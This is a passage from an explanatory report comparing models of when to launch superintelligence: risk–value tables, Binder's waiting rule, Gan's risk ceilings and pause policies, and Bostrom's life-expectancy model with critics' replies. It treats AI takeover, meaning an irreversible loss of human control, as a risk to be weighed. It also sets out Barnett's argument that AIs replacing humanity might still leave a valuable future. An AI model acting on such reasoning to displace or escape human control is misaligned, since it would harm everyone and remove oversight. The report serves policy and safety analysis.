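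Muñoz Morán then combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. Risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, return in a second dangerous period, or decline exponentially. He calls the dangerous periods "great filters". Value can stay constant, grow with the first, second or third power of time, or grow exponentially up to a cap. The cubic pattern is a common way to model expansion through space. His table gives the benefit of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, in years of the present world's value:

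| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Capped exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 203 |

The smallest benefit is about four hours and the largest is 54,600 years, around 100 million times as much. Neither the time of perils nor cubic growth in value accounts for this difference alone. Moving from constant risk to a time of perils multiplies the benefit by 18 if value is constant, but by about 160,000 if value grows cubically, because the most valuable centuries come late and few civilisations reach them under constant risk. A second dangerous period lowers the benefit by just under a fifth.

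Some figures in the report's text conflict with its table. For example, the text says the benefit under a time of perils is 11 million times as large with cubic growth as with constant value, but the table implies about 6 million.

The benefit of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. If risk and value stay constant, extending the reduction from five years to 50 multiplies the benefit by almost ten, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases the benefit by less than half. Muñoz Morán doubts that many efforts reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have acted later anyway.

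A commenter on *How bad would human extinction be?*, the shorter version of the report, objected to the default risk of one in 10,000 a year after the dangerous period. That risk implies a chance of only about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years. He suggested treating the risk as constant but unknown. If all values of r, the risk per century, are equally likely from 0 to 100%, the chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is then about one in 10,000.

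The expected length of the future changes less. Adding up these chances over a billion years gives only about 16 centuries, because the assumption starts with even odds of extinction in the first century. A risk known to be 50% per century would give one century. The result depends mainly on how much probability the estimator gives to extremely low risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to surviving a billion years. A 10% chance of surviving that long would by itself give an expected length of at least 100 million years.

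Muñoz Morán agreed that nobody should anchor on his default settings, which have little data behind them. His report provides much stronger evidence about which assumptions matter than about any single value in the table.

### If AI replaces humanity

All these models assume that nothing of value follows extinction. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects that this assumption doesn't fit an AI takeover. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxies empty, but AIs that replaced humanity could settle them and have worthwhile lives of their own. If so, preventing a takeover would change who inhabits the future but not whether anyone does, and Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed would be much weaker.

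Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, so replacement by AI would count if it caused such a loss. But the definition doesn't determine whether it would. Ord considers the related case of a civilisation whose values drift until something very different has taken its place, and thinks it unclear whether that would generally be better or worse.

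The best reply is that a populated future can still be worth very little. AIs that took over might not be conscious, or might have goals that produce little wellbeing for anyone. And if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, a civilisation whose goals came from a failure of training seems unlikely to reach one. This reply doesn't require AI futures to be worthless. Let q be the value of a future under AI takeover, as a share of the value of one without it. Preventing a takeover then gains a fraction 1 − q of the value of a future without one. Even if q is 0.9, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth as much as the galaxies that would recede out of reach during a delay of millions of years.

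Barnett's objection is stronger when waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. The eight-year pause, for example, loses 0.5% through pandemics and unforeseen risks. If the chance of avoiding takeover without the pause is 60%, the pause has to raise that chance by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile when q is 0, by 0.8 points when q is 0.5, and by almost 5 points when q is 0.9.

If a future under AI takeover has some value, the benefit of preventing takeover is smaller than if it had none. The proportional reduction is larger for people who expect little from a future under human control. Suppose a future under AI takeover achieves 2% of the best achievable value. Taylor puts the value of a future without takeover in 2027 at 21%, so on her estimate the benefit of preventing takeover falls by about a tenth. MacAskill puts it at 4.4%, so on his estimate the benefit falls by nearly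 half.

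## Survival chances when waiting brings safer AI and other dangers

Damon Binder's 2021 model gives a rule for how long humanity should wait for safer AI, based only on the chance of survival. In the model, a safe superintelligence lets humanity achieve its full potential and an unsafe one causes extinction.

### Binder's rule

Let x be the background risk, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity before launch. Let L be the launch risk, the one-off chance that a superintelligence turns out to be unsafe, and let q = 1 − L be the chance that it is safe. Humanity survives t years of waiting with probability e^(−xt), so its chance of coming through is

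W(t) = e^(−xt) × q(t)

and the rate at which this chance changes with the launch date is

W′(t) = e^(−xt) × (q′(t) − x × q(t))

The result is positive while q′ ÷ q is greater than x. Humanity should therefore wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance that AI is safe exceeds the yearly background risk. The joint pause considered earlier raised the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 70% in eight years, a proportional gain of about 1.9% a year. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers imply a background risk of 0.06% a year, about one-thirtieth of that gain.

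To find the launch risk worth accepting, suppose L falls at a constant proportional rate r. Then q′ = r × L, and the gain equals the background risk when r × L = x × (1 − L), or

L = x ÷ (x + r)

The table applies this formula to an AI that would be 50% likely to cause extinction if launched today. The first two rows use Binder's figures for x and r.

| Background risk x | Yearly fall in launch risk r | Launch risk accepted | Years of waiting | Chance of coming through |
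|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 118 | 85% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 | 54% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the early years. In the first row, launching immediately gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting ten years raises it to 81%, twenty years to 91% and thirty years to nearly 95%. The last nine years add less than one percentage point, so a government that launched in year 30 instead of the best date, year 39, would lose little. Launching in year 10 instead of year 20 would lower the chance of survival by about ten percentage points.

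Any constant background risk also means that launching eventually becomes the right choice, however dangerous the AI still is. If the background risk is x per year, the chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is at most e^(−xt). Waiting longer than ln(1 ÷ q) ÷ x years is therefore worse than launching now, where q is the chance of surviving a launch today. If q is 50%, that limit is 693 years for a background risk of 0.1% a year and 69 years for 1%.

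The rule compares each date only with the dates just before and after it. If safety research stalls for a few years and then recovers, following the rule means launching during the stall, even if waiting through it would give a better chance of survival. Someone who expects uneven progress has to calculate W(t) for every date.

### Why a government or firm would launch earlier

A government cares about its own survival, and many events that would destroy it would leave humanity alive, so its x is higher than humanity's. Binder suggested that a government threatened by nuclear war might put its x near 1% a year even in fairly peaceful times. Such a government would launch AI once the risk from launching fell to 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until that risk is 1%.

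A firm may worry more about a rival than about war. If it sees a 20% chance each year that a competitor will launch first, and regards that as ruin, then by the same formula it would accept a launch risk of 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

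These differences mean that sharing a safety technique can raise the risk of extinction. Suppose a careful developer has a launch risk of 5% and will wait about 16 years for it to fall to 1%. A less careful government, with a launch risk of 50%, would wait 17 years for its risk to fall to 9%, so the careful developer launches first. If the careful developer publishes a technique that cuts the government's launch risk to 8%, the government launches at once. Humanity then faces an 8% risk of extinction, instead of the roughly 2.6% it would have faced from the careful developer's launch and the background risk during the wait. Sharing the technique does harm here only because a more careful developer was about to launch first. If the government was going to launch at 9% anyway, the technique helps.

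### What moves the two rates

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. McAleese estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003% existential risk a year, some 300 times less than the yearly reduction in AI risk. If these were the only other dangers, a delay of a thousand years would add little risk.

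The larger danger comes from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, x rises to about 0.09% a year, which is still less than a tenth of the yearly gain from alignment research. But the risk may not be spread evenly, since much of it would arrive with particular inventions. If AI came first and was aligned, humanity would face one dangerous transition instead of several. Hurrying AI so that it came first would leave less time for alignment research, so McAleese prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

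Slowing technology in general could prolong dangers that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, partly because growth brings protective technologies sooner.

McAleese's assumption of steady progress matters as much as the starting figures. If launch risk falls by one percentage point every year, the best wait under the rule is the full 50 years it takes to reach zero, which gives a 96% chance of survival. If launch risk falls by 2% of its current level each year, it starts falling at the same pace but then slows. The best wait is then about 124 years, with a launch risk of 4% and an 86% chance of survival. McAleese expects a growing number of researchers, and work that becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, to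 offset diminishing returns. That is plausible for the first few points, since going from 50% to 49% removes only a fiftieth of the remaining risk, but going from 2% to 1% means removing half of it.

Other events can change these rates:

- War adds little to the direct risk of extinction, but it can slow the fall in launch risk. Hostile governments are less likely to agree on safety rules and more likely to race.
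- Cheap, plentiful hardware that nobody has yet used for advanced AI, called a hardware overhang, would let more groups build a superintelligence. Some would be too poor to employ a safety team, and agreements would be harder to reach.
- Genetic enhancement of human intelligence could speed up alignment research, though it would speed up AI as well. McAleese thinks alignment might gain more, because developers can build AI by trial and error while alignment may require more foresight.

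### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

Binder's rule requires a value for r, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing r. The model covers the takeoff period from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. A company divides its computing power, or compute, between customers (45%), research that makes AI more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

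The danger per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model at that level, which Gan calls state hazard. This hazard comes from the AI itself, whereas McAleese uses "state risk" for dangers such as nuclear war. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each further step in capability, which exists because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves both hazards.

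If the monthly dangers add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to H = 1.386. Spending twice as long at every capability level would double the total danger from operating models and leave the danger from advancing unchanged. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge.

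To set the productivity of safety research, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This requires research to produce 0.0861 units of knowledge a month, with each month's research removing 8.3% of all later danger. Twelve months of research multiply later danger by e^(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.356, which lowers H from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total is 0.511, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.511) = 40%.

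This amounts to a 64% fall in danger over a year, compared with 10% in Binder's example and 2% in the first year of McAleese's. Research during takeoff might well be more productive, because researchers could use much more capable AI. But the rate matters: with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the launch risk acceptable under Binder's rule would be about 0.1% if danger fell by 64% a year, 1% if it fell by 10%, and 5% if it fell by 2%.

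### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

The regulator in Gan's model promises to keep to a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling caps the monthly danger at 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline requires each capability level to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake.

A guarantee has to hold for the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out. This is a worst-case standard and not an expected value: a 1% chance that safety research is nearly useless counts as much as a 50% chance. Gan first works out when no policy could meet it:

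1. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes ln 57, or about 4.05 units of knowledge.
2. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share from 5% to 100% multiplies learning by 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74.
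3. At the assumed productivity, the company then gains 0.236 units a month and needs 4.05 ÷ 0.236, or about 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If productivity is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57% of the assumed figure, no policy can keep both promises.

This test is generous, because it leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan therefore proposes a policy that a company could follow, called learn-then-replay. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops AI on the original schedule, one year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then follow the original schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety.

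During this second phase, learning runs at 2.59 times its normal rate. At the assumed productivity, the company gains 0.0861 × (12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59), or about 6.85 units of knowledge, over the 30 months. It needs 4.74, more than in the first test because the last step in capability adds as much danger as operating the model. The policy therefore keeps both promises if productivity is at least 4.74 ÷ 6.85, or 69% of the assumed figure. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

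If research is 69% as productive as assumed, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and a 2% risk if it is fully as productive as assumed. Gan compares the 8% with the 75% risk from developing at full speed, but the 75% applies at full productivity. Less productive research would also make full-speed development more dangerous, so the comparison understates the policy's benefit.

At half the assumed productivity, no policy can fulfill both promises. But Gan's formulas imply that learn-then-replay would still leave a risk of about 22%, compared with 94% at full speed. A regulator who weighed outcomes by their probability would probably choose learn-then-replay even without a guarantee.

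If the danger were at its ceiling of 0.0492 in each of 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The policy's risk is much lower because the danger reaches the ceiling only at the very end, so the ceiling itself is not the main reason the risk is low.

### What customers give up

Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months under this policy, so they lose all of the service value over two years but only 13% over five years. Most of the five-year value comes in the later years because compute keeps growing and better models make each unit of compute more useful. At full speed, the first five years are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two.

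If a regulator had enough evidence to rule out any productivity below the assumed figure, it could adopt a less demanding policy. The version that gives up the least value would spend 7.5 months on learning and lose 4.1% of five-year value. It would leave an 8% risk instead of 2%, because it has no safety margin at that productivity.

These losses ignore whether customers survive to use the services, and adjusting for survival reverses the comparison. At full speed, a 75% risk of catastrophe within 18 months means customers can expect at most about 31% of the planned five-year value. Under learn-then-replay, they can expect about 80% (0.92 × 0.87), even at the lower productivity.

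### When further delay stops helping

For a short pause, Gan calculates the danger that each extra month removes:

value of a month = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

Like Binder's rule, this calculation weighs the knowledge gained by waiting against the risk of waiting. At the start of takeoff, a month of waiting is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The value falls to zero at month 15.9 of the 18-month schedule. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little danger remains that new knowledge could reduce. The zero point moves to month 16.7 if the company shifts its capability research to safety during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

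The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues for slowing down late in takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning. It cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, to 15%, if the company moves its capability research to safety. Starting later is better if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of early knowledge also stops applying to later models. The best time to start is then month 9.2, when a pause cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate one. A late pause is also more valuable if danger continues after takeoff, but the main scenario assumes it doesn't.

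If safety research produces nothing, some slowdowns raise the risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the company waits while its models are fairly safe and then uses the compute it has accumulated to pass through the dangerous levels faster.

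This is the opposite of McAleese's worry about unused hardware. Gan's result assumes that each step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast steps are more dangerous, a pause could backfire by letting unused compute build up. The AI Futures Project warns that this compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends.

### Which numbers are judgments

Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project: an 18-month takeoff, a 75% risk at full speed, a 40% risk under regulation, three leading companies, and about a year for a rival to catch up. The project gave its risk and takeoff figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Its 40% figure was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan, not the project, assumes that a 12-month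 pause at the start would result in the same 40% risk.

The guarantee depends on the guess about the pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, varies this guess, which moves the fitted productivity between 0.060 and 0.117 a month. By the calculation above, these values correspond to a pause that leaves a risk of about 50% and 30%, respectively. If each model is as dangerous as in the main scenario, 0.060 is 70% of the assumed productivity, barely above the 69% that learn-then-replay needs. An error of ten percentage points in this one guess would therefore remove nearly all of the policy's safety margin.

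The 75% figure is also high compared with other forecasts. Gan cites a 25% estimate for an AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers. Replacing 75% with 25%, 10% or 5% leaves the productivity thresholds of 57% and 69% unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. At 5%, the ceiling falls from 0.0492 to 0.0018 a month, so a regulator who kept the original ceiling would be making a much weaker commitment.

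Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months makes the guarantee easier to keep but far more expensive:

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on monthly danger | 0.0492 | 0.0358 |
| Productivity below which no policy works | 57% | 50% |
| Productivity that learn-then-replay needs | 69% | 59% |
| Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | 8% | 7% |
| Five-year service value given up | 13% | 43% |

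The company has 48 months to learn instead of 30, but customers receive nothing until month 48 of the 60 months counted. The cost of the cheapest policy at the full assumed productivity rises much less, from 4.1% to 6.1%. The takeoff could also be shorter than assumed, which would leave less time to learn before the deadline. The published medians that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months.

### A rival that keeps developing AI

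The deadline reflects how the rival limits delay, but not the danger from the rival's own AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do.

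In this version, a ceiling can raise the global risk. If the leader meets it by slowing down late in takeoff, its own risk falls, but the global risk rises because the rival can catch up when both have highly capable AI.

Even the benefit of a joint pause depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes, for instance by intervening against the other. If it can, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk. If the second country continues until it finishes too, the risk is 79%.

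## Expected years of life for people alive today

Under Binder's rule, humanity can wait decades for safer AI, because only the small yearly chance of extinction counts against waiting. People alive today lose more by waiting because they are also ageing. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom applies the same kind of trade-off to their remaining years of life. He finds that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. This is surprising because his *Astronomical Waste* put safety far ahead of speed.

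### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people who never get superintelligence have 40 years left on average. That is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. A successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years and a failed one kills everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

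which means when x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%.

This break-even risk depends on how much life a success adds and who gets it. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If a tenth of them got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. Failure could also be worse than death, and if it meant 1,400 years as bad as the good ones are good, the break-even risk would be 49%.

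### The best date to launch

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Bostrom's formula for the best date uses these symbols:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.0007.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
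- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form.

Expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term counts the years people live before launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at launch by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

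t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, so r = 0.105. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243 = 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.5 ÷ 2.68, or 19%.

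| Launch after | Still alive | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 15 years | 69% | 10% | 876 |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |

Compared with launching at the best date, launching at year 5 or year 15 reduces expected years of life by less than 4%, while launching immediately reduces them by 23%. The exact date therefore matters much less than whether people wait at all.

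The formula also implies that the best time to launch is as soon as the risk is at or below (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). With safety progress of 10% a year, that threshold is 19% whatever the risk is today, so the wait is eight months if the initial risk is 20% and 16 years if it is 99%. The threshold is 69% if progress is only 1% a year and about 3% if it is 50% a year. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting barely reduces the risk, and very fast progress does so because the risk soon falls to the threshold. If the initial risk is 50%, the best time to launch is immediately with progress of 1% a year, and after 3.9 years with progress of 50% a year.

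A commenter who recalculated Bostrom's table found that the wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year should be 31.4 years, not 14.3. The commenter also worried that the model would never lead to a launch, since people who reran it each year would always get the same instruction to wait. That doesn't happen in this version, because the risk keeps falling. After five years it is 30%, and the formula then gives a further wait of 4.4 years.

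Other commenters objected to the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom agreed was somewhat arbitrary. The figure has a large effect on the choice between building advanced AI now and never building it, but very little on the best date. In the example, the best wait is 11.2 years if success gives people 200 years of life and 9.1 years if it makes them immortal.

### How many people die during the wait

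The assumed death rate matters more. At 2.5% a year, more than 200 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die next year. In fact, the 170,000 deaths a day mentioned earlier add up to 62 million a year, or 0.75%. The average person may well have 40 years left, but relatively few deaths come in the first decade. The model applies the same rate every year, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait.

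Setting m₀ to 0.75% lengthens the wait in the example from 9.4 years to 20 and lowers the risk at launch to 6%. That wait is too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A realistic wait for these inputs is between 9.4 and 20 years.

The death rate can also determine whether a pause is worthwhile. The eight-year joint pause considered earlier raised the chance of avoiding AI takeover from 60% to 70%. If a takeover would kill everyone, the pause lengthens average life as long as fewer than about 14% of people die during it (1 − 60 ÷ 70). At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 18% would die, so the pause would shorten average life. At the present death rate, about 6% would die, and the pause is clearly worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive today.

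The best launch date also differs between people. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best date earlier.

He considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. On this view, the young have much to lose if a launch fails, and the old have little to gain if it succeeds. He answers that people undervalue late life because it now tends to come with illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

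### When the discount rate decides

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Discounting at a rate of ρ has the same effect on the value of a lifetime as adding ρ to each death rate. A successful launch today is then worth 1 ÷ (m₁ + ρ) discounted years, and never launching is worth 1 ÷ (m₀ + ρ).

| Discount rate | Successful launch now | Never launching | Break-even risk |
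|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,400 | 40 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 63.6 | 25.0 | 61% |
| 3% | 32.6 | 18.2 | 44% |
| 5% | 19.7 | 13.3 | 32% |

If safety research makes no progress and the risk stays at 50%, launching now is worth 31.8 years (half of 63.6) at a discount rate of 1.5%, compared with 25.0 for never launching. At 3%, launching now is worth 16.3 years and never launching is worth 18.2. The advice changes from "launch now" to "never launch" at a discount rate of about 2.4%, but even at 3% the two options differ by only about two discounted years.

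The discount rate matters much less when safety research reduces the risk quickly. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years with no discounting to 10.4, 11.3 and 12.5 years at the three rates in the table. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately at a discount rate of 1.5% and to wait 142 years at 3%. The 142-year wait amounts to another "never", since nobody alive today is likely to live that long.

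### Better lives and diminishing returns

Superintelligence might also make life better. Bostrom represents this by giving each year after a successful launch a higher weight than a year before it. He then allows for diminishing returns, meaning that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The value of x discounted, quality-weighted years becomes

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

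where a higher γ means that returns diminish faster. His main value for γ is 0.26. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67. People with this value would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, because they would need at least a 60% chance of winning.

The table shows how the advice for a 50% initial risk changes as each assumption is added to those above it.

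| | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | now | now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | now | now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns | now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If the quality of life doubles after launch, discounting no longer leads to never launching, and a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it. At 10% progress, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Improving life further has a limited effect, because a better life also gives people more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. If life after launch were ten times as good, the wait would be 4.1 years, and no improvement could bring it below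 3.6.

Diminishing returns lengthen the wait moderately. In the simple choice between now and never, they lower the break-even risk from 97% to 93%, and someone would need a γ of about 0.8 to refuse a 50% risk. Bostrom relies on estimates of 0.15 to 0.35 from research on how people value length of life. Applying them to lives of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation, and his results would support more caution if people valued the later centuries much less than these estimates suggest.

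### Before and after AGI exists

So far Bostrom has assumed that AGI is ready to launch and that safety research advances at a steady pace. He next separates the time until AGI exists from a deliberate pause between that point and wide deployment. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems.

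In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then at 25% for a year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% after that. A risk of 50% today would be 39% when AGI arrives and 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. Pausing for five more years would lower it only to 16%. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years, given a 3% discount rate, doubled quality of life and diminishing returns.

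If people can also choose how quickly to develop AGI, the best policy in the model is to develop it immediately and launch after the same 1.3-year pause, hence the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, but fewer people die before launch. At a death rate of 2.5%, a person alive today has a 72% chance of reaching a successful launch with hurrying and 68% without. At the present death rate of 0.75%, the chances are 73% with hurrying and 76% without, so the case for hurrying would depend on the discount rate and the better quality of life.

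The advice to hurry also assumes that the only downside of racing to AGI is losing the safety research people would have done in the meantime. In the main version of Bostrom's model, AGI adds no danger until it is deployed, whereas in Gan's model operating advanced systems is itself dangerous. Bostrom tests a related possibility by doubling the death rate once AGI exists, as might happen if weaker AI helped people make bioweapons. If AGI were available now with an 80% risk, the higher death rate would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

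### Letting safety tests decide

In the last version of the model, the launch date can depend on what people learn while they wait. Nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk.

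If AGI were available now, the first test would come after about two months, when the average risk had fallen to 40%. A pass would lower the risk estimate to 24%, and a fail would raise it to 64%. The best policy is to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

| Safety progress after the first 1.3 years | Average wait without and with tests | Average risk without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
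|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for five years, then 2% | 3.90 → 5.05 years | 22.9% → 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 10% a year for five years, then 2% | 6.30 → 4.23 years | 15.4% → 16.9% | 3.0% |

Tests can thus lengthen or shorten the average wait. In the second row they raise the average risk at launch, because people launch sooner when a system turns out to be fairly safe. The gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to the assumed tests being infrequent and insensitive. The gains disappear if leaders would launch regardless of the results.

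### Future people and actual preferences

Critics most often object to what the calculation leaves out. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that it omits future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

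The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly pointed out in the comments that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. Older people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. He agreed that the model doesn't include a wish for the world not to end. He sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethics, but worth studying separately.

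Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this much too generous to the view. He argued that, under the same view, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared about all possible future people. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but denied that they would be indifferent to extinction, even if everyone now alive could live happily until then.

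Even a modest concern for future generations can delay the launch by years, because expected years of life fall slowly as the launch moves past the best date. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away, and people still expect about 1,000 years of life. In the main example, the same sacrifice moves the launch from 9.4 years away to almost 20 and cuts the risk from 19% to 6%. In the model, launching early is therefore best only for people who give extinction almost no weight beyond the deaths of those now alive.

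### A chance that everyone dies, or the death of almost everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to be read as the expected fraction of people who die, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter objected that nearly everyone would call it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The commenter added that the gamble with everyone's life should seem even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because killing 97% would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

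Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points explain why the lottery might be worse than the gamble, but not why anyone should accept the gamble. The objection also applies to the later models, in which launching is often optimal at risks of around 20%.

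### Life extension without superintelligence

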